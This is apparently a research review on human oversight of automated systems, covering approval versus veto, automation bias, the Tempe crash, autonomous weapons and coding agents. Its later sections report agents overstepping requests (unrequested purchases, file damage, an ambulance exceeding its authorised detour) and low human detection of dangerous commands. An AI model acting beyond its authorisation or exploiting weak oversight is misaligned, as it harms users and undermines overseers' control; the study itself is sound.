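The difference in reaction time was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but the researchers measured it somewhat differently for the two arrangements. Under traded control, they counted a reaction when the driver took control from the car, and under shared control, when the driver began to push against the car's steering. They measured time to collision the same way for both, and there the advantage of shared control was only about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). The time-to-collision result is better evidence that shared control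 helps, and it suggests that the benefit is fairly modest.

Drivers also tended to rate shared control higher for safety, trust, cooperation and having sufficient control. They felt about equally responsible under shared and traded control. Some said they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into a manoeuvre, while others felt this way when traded control left them with little to do. Unexpectedly, drivers tended to feel more in control on drives when they reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make the driver's contribution more noticeable. If so, a design that makes people feel more in control could also let them react too late.

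Supervisors may stay more alert when they can act on what they notice. People who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as time passes. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a 2007 experiment by Parsons and colleagues in which this decline disappeared. Participants watched for threats to a drone and could click a mouse to destroy any they detected. They might not have stayed as alert if they had been clicking "approve" on a long list of routine actions, because destroying a threat had a visible effect, whereas most approvals only let the machine do what it was going to do anyway.

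### Reviewing AI recommendations

More recent experiments have mostly studied people who review AI recommendations and make the final decision. These experiments therefore test approval, and they show that it is a weak safeguard when the recommendations are biased or wrong. For example, the Italian and German professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

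Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in 2025. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI system that they could reject without penalty. When people had no advice, or advice with no racial preference, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

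Expertise and training do not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Although these doctors could have ignored the model and relied on the case notes, they averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received the unaltered advice.

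A reviewer with automation bias may not look at the other evidence, may look at it and explain it away, or may look without taking it in. More time helps mainly with the first problem. The other two may persist even with plenty of time, especially if the reviewer saw the machine's answer first.

None of these experiments had a group that watched with a veto, so they cannot show that supervisors would have done better. A supervisor who sees the same recommendation could be just as biased, and would also have to remember to object. But the experiments count against the assumption that someone who has to approve an action will check the evidence first.

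### Losing the skill to intervene

The most direct evidence that people lose skills they leave to a machine comes from medicine. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes a 2025 study of doctors in several hospitals who had used AI for some months to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When they examined patients without it, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from about 28% before the AI arrived to 22%.

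The study was observational, so something else may have changed during those months, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. People who have relied more on satellite navigation have poorer spatial memory when they navigate without it, although this may be because people with a poor sense of direction use it more. A three-year follow-up found the same association over time, which makes that explanation less likely to account for all of it. In an experiment on essay writing, people who had used a language model remembered less of their own text and continued to do worse when they later wrote without it.

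*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* argues that people can relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them, but often not fast enough for an emergency. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas can retrain over several weeks, but a driver who has forgotten how to handle a skid has no time to retrain when the car starts to slide.

It is unclear whether approving each action preserves skill better than watching with a veto. Approvers get regular practice if they form a judgement before seeing the machine's, but if they only confirm its answer, they may get no more practice than a supervisor does. Even active involvement may not be enough, because the doctors in the colonoscopy study were actively examining patients throughout and still seem to have got worse at it.

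### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path correctly.

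The car's software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded when 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself. The operator's veto was therefore almost the only protection left.

The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, so the veto could have worked. The car did not alert the operator until it was too late.

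The safety board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and doing too little about complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Together, these failings and the smaller crew made the operator's veto much harder to use well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

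The operator could not practically have approved each movement, but the car could have checked regularly that the operator was watching the road, and slowed to a stop if not. Inattention would then have counted as a refusal. This design keeps the speed of a veto but removes its most dangerous feature, which is that the machine continues when nobody is watching.

### Reported approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for the report described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

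The army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of what the analysts looked at, how long they took and how often they refused.

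If the officers' account is accurate, the approvals gave very little protection. The system would have wrongly identified about ten of every 100 people it marked. Checking each person's sex would have caught any women among those ten but none of the men, however long an officer spent on it. To find the remaining errors, the officer needed separate evidence about who each person was and what they did.

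Unlike the operator in Tempe, these officers responded each time. Replacing approval with a veto would not have helped, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would presumably also let it pass under a veto. Requiring approval in Tempe would not have been enough either, unless the operator had been given enough time to answer. In both cases, the person had the formal power to prevent the deaths but lacked, or did not seek, the information needed to use it.

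### What would settle more

This evidence does not show that approval generally gives people more control than a veto. A veto has a clear advantage when people cannot answer before the deadline and waiting is dangerous, as does approval when people often fail to respond and a wrong action would do more harm than a missed one. When people do respond, their workload, the display and the evidence they have seem to matter at least as much as the choice between approval and a veto. Shared control looks promising for continuous tasks such as steering, but it has no obvious equivalent for authorising a strike or rejecting a job applicant.

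Simulators don't reproduce all the conditions of real supervision. The drivers in George and colleagues' study met eight failures in about 14 minutes and knew that the car might make mistakes, but a real supervisor may see nothing go wrong for months. Participants also know that nobody will die, and they rarely have a superior who wants faster decisions or a lawyer who will ask why they disagreed with the computer. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also cannot show how much skill they would lose in a year.

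An experiment with realistically rare failures would have to be very large. Suppose approvers catch 80% of a machine's errors and supervisors catch 60%. Researchers would need about 80 errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. If the machine makes one error in every 1,000 actions, each group would need to handle 80,000 actions. At 200 actions per session, that is 400 sessions for each group, whereas the 2005 drone experiment had 24 sessions in total.

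Adding known errors to real work would be a better approach. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags to test whether the screeners notice them. A company that uses AI to select job applicants could randomly assign its recruiters to one of two arrangements. Under approval, the software would send no invitation or rejection until a recruiter agreed. Under the veto, it would send each one after a day unless a recruiter objected. Both groups would see the same applications and explanations.

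If one recommendation in 50 were deliberately wrong, about 4,000 recommendations per group would be enough to detect the difference between catching 80% of the errors and catching 60%, or somewhat more because the same recruiters would make many of the decisions. The researchers should also vary how many recommendations arrive per hour, to find the rate at which approval stops working. They would have to count the good recommendations that recruiters blocked as well as the bad ones they caught. Testing the recruiters without the software at the start and again after a year would show whether one role preserves their skill better than the other.

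The added errors would make recruiters somewhat more alert, so the company should keep them as rare as it can. It would also have to stop every added error from taking effect, including those that recruiters let through, so that no applicant lost an interview because of the experiment.

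## Can limits set before activation count as human control?

Approval and a veto both require a person who can act while the machine is running. With some weapons nobody can, because they fly out of radio contact or attack too quickly for anyone to intervene. People can still decide beforehand what type of target such a weapon may attack, in what area, for how long and under what conditions. Writers disagree about whether these decisions are a form of meaningful control or a substitute for it.

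### A decision about particular lives

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that advance limits are not enough. Asaro proposes a treaty requiring an "informed and considered human decision regarding those lives" for every use of lethal force. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro counts a weapon as autonomous if it carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control, however carefully somebody planned the mission.

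Legally, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it threatens enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and supports one side against the other. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, or he may be defending his family against robbers. Asaro thinks that telling the difference takes interpretation, and that the context can change within a day, so a judgement made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

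The other part is moral and does not depend on how well machines perform. Asaro compares killing in war with a trial, where the defendant has a right to have people consider whether a rule fits the case. Even a program that made fewer mistakes than judges would not be an acceptable replacement for them. More precise limits on a weapon would not meet this objection.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe Asaro as demanding a "near-time decision", but the principle seems to depend less on how close the decision is to the strike than on whom it is about. An officer who fires a long-range missile at a particular command post has decided about the people inside it, even if the missile takes an hour to arrive, whereas an officer who releases a weapon against "any armoured vehicle" has not decided about anyone in particular. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization*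 (2023), a report from a campaign for new law on these weapons, similarly objects that when someone activates an autonomous weapon, nobody knows exactly who or what it will strike, or where and when.

### Control at the planning stage

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, replies that the law governs people's decisions to attack and the effects of those decisions. No rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A human has to judge whether the weapon, given its abilities, will have lawful effects in the circumstances.

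NATO's procedures show how people can make that judgement before launch. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets. The commander's staff then work out what effects they need, select and check targets, and compare the available weapons, rejecting any they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians. The unit that receives the mission repeats the analysis in more detail before its commander approves the attack. Commanders can also set stricter limits for a unit they do not trust to make its own checks during the attack. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot make such checks should have the strictest limits.

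The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach also places control at the planning stage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report for that government by the Advisory Council on International Affairs, describes this as a shift in accountability, not a gap. Responsibility presumably moves from whoever would have fired to those who planned the attack.

NATO's process distinguishes a specific target, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y", from a type of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind. When a vehicle of the right kind turns up unexpectedly, staff must collect more information and someone with authority must approve the attack. A weapon that finds and attacks vehicles on its own skips this step, unless approving the type in advance counts as approving every vehicle of that type, and Asaro would say that it does not.

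Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the effect in space or time, and that military rank and legal duties help to make someone answerable for it. But they think Roorda wrongly assumes that today's procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A weapon can fail the tracing condition even if its commander follows every procedure.

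Wood (2026) defends advance limits using a hypothetical anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or release it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or give it a list of markings that it must not strike. Wood argues, using Sean Welsh's terms, that people must be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the machine applies them. Wood adds that anyone who demands more would also have to object to anti-tank mines and long-range artillery.

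Wood also rejects the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat that adjusts an office to suit its owner's body temperature. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague's medical condition gives the owner a moral reason to keep it warm. The thermostat has not responded to that reason, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has merely been forgetful. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, but negligently.

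This is a very weak standard for control. Wood says elsewhere that a machine extends its user's will only if the user can reasonably foresee its effects, and the blind shooter cannot foresee where the bullets will land. If blind firing counts as control, then advance limits do too, but knowing that a weapon is under control no longer helps anyone decide whether to release it. If control does require foresight, it matters how long after activation the user can still foresee what the weapon will do.

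### From a chosen target to a nine-hour search

Most fire-and-forget missiles lock on to a target that the operator has selected and then follow it without help. The operator may be unable to call the missile back. Amoroso and Tamburrini still give this arrangement the highest level of human control on their scale, and Asaro's principle seems to allow it.

Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which the operator marks out an area and the missile searches it for a target. The missile cannot circle and wait, so firing it makes sense only if the operator already believes the area contains something worth hitting. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they find a link missing between the operator's decision and the specific object hit, because the operator decides that the missile should destroy something in the area and the missile's software selects the target.

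An earlier version of Brimstone had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to add laser guidance to the missiles so that a person could select the target. A military that wanted to use the weapon therefore did not consider the box sufficient there. A box may still be sufficient elsewhere, because an operator could be much more confident about one drawn around a column of tanks in an empty desert.

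Israel's Harpy NG, which hunts radars rather than vehicles, adds more time between activation and attack. It can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars without further human action. Suppose its operators release it over open fields where they know there is a mobile radar. Three hours later, the enemy drives the radar to a hospital inside the same area. The weapon then attacks the type of target its operators specified, in the area and period they allowed, but they had assessed the danger to civilians for a radar in a field, not one at a hospital.

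Cases like this are why Amoroso and Tamburrini reject "boxed autonomy" unless the limits are very tight. They also object to the wider loop because a state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, but after launch nobody acting for the state can fulfil it.

### Making the setting predictable

Outside war, designers can often change the setting to suit the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, suggest separate lanes for automated cars. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope", the space within which a robot works. To automate dishwashing, engineers built a small enclosure in which a simple machine can do the job, rather than a robot that handles plates at a sink as a person would. Another philosopher, Scott Robbins, has applied the idea to AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. Robbins argues that people can confine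 such a system to settings where it does no harm, provided they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

An envelope does more than a moral operational design domain, which only states where a system may work, and it is more dependable than a forecast. Wood's anti-tank weapon is safe on farmland at night only if the farmers stay at home, and a single farmer rescuing a broken-down tractor would prove that forecast wrong. A wall beside a lane keeps cyclists out regardless of their plans, although they may reasonably resent losing part of the road. Advance limits are therefore more convincing as a form of control for cars than for weapons.

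Armies can seldom build such walls, and their enemies have good reason to get around them. The open sea probably comes closest to a natural envelope, because civilians there are few and easy to spot as they approach.

### Command instead of control

Armies already direct human subordinates through decisions made in advance. Under "mission command", a commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this to machines and replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They credit the phrase to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that people write directives for weapons in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues object to continuous supervision because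 it needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and because it slows down machines whose main advantage is speed.

Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down without asking, to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

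That seems sensible for an ambulance, but the vehicle went beyond what its commander had authorised because its software put the overall purpose first. If a weapon enlarged its search area for the same reason, people outside the original area would lose the protection the limit gave them. To count as control over lethal force, advance limits have to hold when the link fails, which is when mission command gives a subordinate the most freedom.

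Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, cannot exist between a person and a machine, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested machine may be enough. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, so their criticism applies to the architectural view but mostly not to tracking and tracing, which never required a supervisor.

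### Decisions made before the operator's

Operators often get the blame for decisions made in advance, which is another argument for taking those decisions seriously. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that finds an enemy vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone prompts its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

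Trabucco thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether the operator had meaningful control, but expects the public to ask it. Developers had set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Somebody must also have arranged for it to fire if nobody answered, so the apparent request for approval only gave the operator 15 seconds to veto the strike. The wording on the screen may also have mattered, because an operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may decide differently from one who reads that there is a 5% chance it is not.

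Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds that operators of drone swarms in disaster response also tend to get the blame. Longo wants people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, both when it is designed and when it is deployed and reviewed, but warns that organisations turn principles into logs and checklists that may demonstrate control only on paper. A signed list of target types and areas could easily become one of these records.

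These arguments show that people exercise some control when they design a system and plan its use, but not that this control is enough without an operator. The six people might have survived if the planner had forbidden strikes within a kilometre of any home, but they might also have survived if the drone had waited for an answer. Trabucco does not claim that the stages add up to meaningful control.

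### How long a decision stays good

Much of the disagreement turns on how predictable the setting stays between activation and effect. Suppose that civilians enter the area at random, at a steady average rate. Then

chance that someone enters before the strike = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

The rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the setting matters.

| Setting | Average rate of arrivals | Chance of an arrival within 9 hours | Time until the chance reaches 1% |
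|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 1 every 1,000 hours | 0.9% | About 10 hours |
| Farmland at night | 1 every 10 hours | 59% | About 6 minutes |
| Town | 30 an hour | Almost 100% | About 1.2 seconds |

A commander who accepted a 1% risk could let a weapon search the sea for a whole nine-hour flight, but the farmland for only six minutes. In the town, even a very short missile flight would be too long. How tight a time limit must be therefore depends on where the weapon is searching.

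The calculation is too strict when the weapon would not harm the people who arrive. A weapon that reliably ignored tractors, for example, could search farmland for longer. But the calculation is too lenient when the enemy reacts to the weapon. Enemies may move a radar to a hospital because a weapon is overhead, and past rates of movement are little help in predicting that. Against such an enemy, the commander needs a much shorter limit or somebody who can call off the attack.

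A low enough risk should satisfy Roorda and Wood, because the commander's judgement would still be correct when the weapon struck. Asaro's principle would also require the commander to know which people the attack would hit, as with a missile locked on to a chosen target. A commander might be certain that every ship in an area was an enemy warship without having made a decision about any particular crew.

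Armed forces could measure how quickly their judgements go out of date. They could take old surveillance footage of different kinds of places, have officers judge whether an attack would be lawful at one point in the footage, and check how often that judgement would have been wrong ten minutes, an hour and nine hours later. The results would suggest a maximum search time for each kind of place, and engineers could program the weapon to deactivate when that time ran out.

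## What happens when a system has no single intended purpose

Officers can work out how long a radar-hunting weapon may search because they know what it is for. A general-purpose AI model has no single job. One customer may use it to write code, another to book travel and a third to analyse intelligence reports. The model becomes an agent, and chooses most of its own steps, if a company connects it to email, databases or a payment system. Anyone who wants to fit human control to the system's purpose has to decide which purpose they mean.

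### Why one setting fits badly

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) quote Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. They conclude that people should judge particular systems and applications rather than AI as a whole.

Even after release, a system's maker sees only part of what customers do with it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. About half were for software engineering. Others included retrieving patients' medical records, trading cryptocurrency and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

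The user then describes the task in ordinary language, which leaves gaps. A user who writes "Sort out my trip to Lyon" has not specified whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, and may not have decided. Travellers, like the artists Cao writes about, may discover what they want only when they see the options.

The agent's steps also differ greatly in the damage they can do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 500-step task would include about four irreversible steps. To control those four, a user would have to answer 500 requests if every step needed approval, or be watching when each of the four came up if they had only a veto. Approval suits the irreversible steps and a veto suits most of the others, so a single setting for the whole agent will be wrong for some steps.

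The user also has to do more than supervise. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person must pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and foresee the consequences.

### When the agent decides what the evidence means

In the April 2026 paper on military agents built on large language models, Davidovic argues that a person can approve the final step of a task and still have very little influence on the outcome. The main example is data fusion, which combines information from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports arrive at different speeds and often conflict. Older software needed standard inputs and goals that programmers had set in advance. With an agent, a commander could write that one of several trucks may contain a hostage and ask which one. The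 agent could then compare every feed and find, say, a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

No public evidence shows that current products of this kind, such as Anduril's Lattice, have a language model at their core. Davidovic expects armed forces to build such agents anyway, because the agents suit the job and because the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in battle management.

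The features that make these agents useful also take decisions away from people. The agent decides whether it has enough evidence, whether to send another drone and when to consult a human. Programmers can write a rule about when to consult a human, but the language model interprets the rule. It also interprets the evidence, for example when a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports a "small convoy". It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.

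The agent's memory affects all of these choices. If tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a less certain match next time. An operator who sees the agent respond differently to two similar situations cannot easily tell whether it had extra information or made a mistake.

Even if a military officer must approve every strike, Davidovic considers that officer's judgement substantial only if it helps explain why the army struck this target and not another. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. A military officer who approves a strike based on evidence selected by an agent is in the prosecutor's position, except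 that no person made the selection. Davidovic concludes that using these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgement that international proposals require.

Davidovic doubts that earlier or closer supervision would solve the problem. People exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but it may later pursue smaller goals that they never considered. Nobody could follow its work in real time without help from another AI system. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the target is right.

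The prosecutor example shows that selecting the evidence can matter more than signing the decision. The signature still has value when the person signing can check what was left out. A prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file, and an officer with time to search the original feeds might find that a truck belongs to a hospital. Commanders have always relied on summaries from their staff, but staff officers can be held responsible for what they leave out. Replacing them with an AI agent is therefore a loss if the purpose of control is responsibility. If the purpose is safety, someone would have to measure whether agents leave out more than staff officers do.

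Davidovic considers banning these uses but thinks a ban is unrealistic because armed forces are already building and buying such agents. Davidovic instead recommends that states stop treating human sign-off as a central safeguard, test the agents more thoroughly, and build in some limits that no language model interprets. States should also limit how far human judgement can be from the outcome, depending on why they wanted that judgement.

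### Writing the reasons down beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can oversee some agents by shaping in advance what the agents do. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. If she approved each action, she would gain very little from having an agent. If she only reviewed overall patterns, she might notice harm too late.

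She therefore writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she reviews what it did and revises the agenda. Because the agent must still hand some decisions back for her approval, Baum and colleagues see their proposal as an addition to ordinary oversight.

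Inspection can reveal problems that approving decisions one at a time would not. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a full diary. Most of the declined requests come from students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group's head cares about supervising her students but never wrote this down. She might have approved each refusal individually, and she notices that the agenda omits supervision only when she sees the refusals together.

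Baum and colleagues use this agenda to apply the tracking condition to agents. The agenda records the more distant reasons behind a task, and the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda does. They also answer the objection that tracking cannot assign responsibility if everyone shares the same reasons. The reasons in this agenda belong to the group's head through her roles as a supervisor and member of her institution.

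They replace the usual search for someone to blame with a duty to answer. The group's head has to explain any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. She can still justify what happened or offer an excuse. If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the software failed to follow it, the provider must also answer. This partly meets the aim of tracing, because affected people know whom to ask, but it leaves open who should pay compensation.

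The account places three conditions on the technology. The agenda must be able to express reasons with exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. The agent's records must let a person compare many actions with the agenda, so providing more explanations than anyone has time to read would not be enough. Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to test them. If a high-risk agent cannot meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues want its users to delay deploying it.

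They acknowledge that the agenda and inspection records could create an illusion of control. Someone can write a long agenda and file the reports without ever reading them. Their proposal is also a philosophical account that nobody has yet tested as a whole. It seems best suited to work where early mistakes are tolerable, because the user learns what is missing by inspecting what went wrong. After a mistake, the group's head can apologise to a student and offer another meeting, but an army might learn what is missing only after killing the wrong person.

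### How people supervise coding agents

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them widely. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

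Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving single actions to monitoring and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The figures do not measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

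People were also less involved in complex work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures come from the model's own classifications, which sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Later figures cast more doubt on approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17%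 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was making that reviewer the default, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to dismiss. Automated review also has a drawback. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents may have little or no control over the reviewer.

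Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal the harm. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

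Developers usually intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said it was to stop a risky command. The sample was not representative and people may misjudge their own habits, but these answers help explain why developers reject plans more often than commands. Developers can see from a plan whether the agent has understood the task, but they may learn very little from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not made its effect clear.

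### An agent that handles invoices

In an invented example, a company uses a general-purpose agent to handle 200 supplier invoices a day. The agent can read email, search purchase orders, update the accounts and prepare bank payments. It takes about ten actions per invoice, or 2,000 a day. A clerk who spent 15 seconds approving each action would need more than eight hours a day and still not have time to check any of them properly.

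The company could begin by defining a purpose for the deployment instead of the model. This agent's purpose is to pay valid invoices on time and pay no more than the company owes. The company can then say which mistakes matter, which it could not do for the model in general. But a single request can change the purpose, for example if a manager asks the agent which employees' expenses look suspicious. The EU's AI Act makes companies responsible for some changes of purpose, but somebody has to notice the change.

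Next, the company could choose the form of control by type of action and by how easily it can undo the result.

| Action | Number a day | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and match documents | About 1,570 | Nothing to undo, if the data stay inside the company | No approval; checks on a sample |
| Enter invoices in the accounts | 200 | Yes | Corrections at the end of the day |
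| Email a supplier with a question | 30 | No, but little harm | Veto for half an hour before sending |
| Pay a known supplier up to €5,000 for a matching order | 180 | With difficulty | Veto until 4 p.m. |
| Make a larger or unmatched payment | 20 | With difficulty | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | Only before the next payment | Approval after a phone call |

The clerk now has 22 approvals a day, which take two and a half hours at six minutes for each payment and 15 for each change of bank details. The industry is moving in this direction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Amazon's system can also let the person edit an action, so the clerk could correct an amount instead of only accepting or refusing the payment.

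Asking for approval less often can catch more mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, finds that the safest number of requests is below the maximum because reviewers tire. If the clerk did as badly as Anthropic's testers, requiring approval for every action would catch about 5% of the harmful ones. If approval were required only for selected types of action, and those types included half of the harmful actions, the clerk would catch 17% of that half, or 8.5% of the total. Both rates are terrible, so the clerk also needs to see the purchase order and delivery note beside each request. The clerk should then do much better than the testers, but the company would have to check by inserting some false invoices.

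Restricting actions by type works only if they are classified correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to classify tools by consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned type were still allowed. In the company's case, "update supplier record" could mean correcting a phone number or redirecting every future payment.

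Yan also tested whether people without software backgrounds could use rules of this kind to control an agent. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject every action, another answered only the requests that an automated reviewer passed on, and a third wrote rules in advance. The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the automated reviewer.

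The rules did badly mainly because they postponed the decisions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The exact differences are uncertain because Yan had assigned some later participants only to the rules group, and people may have wanted a few of the unrequested actions. Even so, a company that marks most actions "ask" leaves most of the judgement to its clerk.

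A correct rule can also fail because it checks one action at a time. Suppose a supplier sends the same €4,500 bill twice under different invoice numbers. Each payment looks routine, but the second is a duplicate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to decide whether to approve an action may lie elsewhere. The clerk therefore needs to see recent payments to the same supplier.

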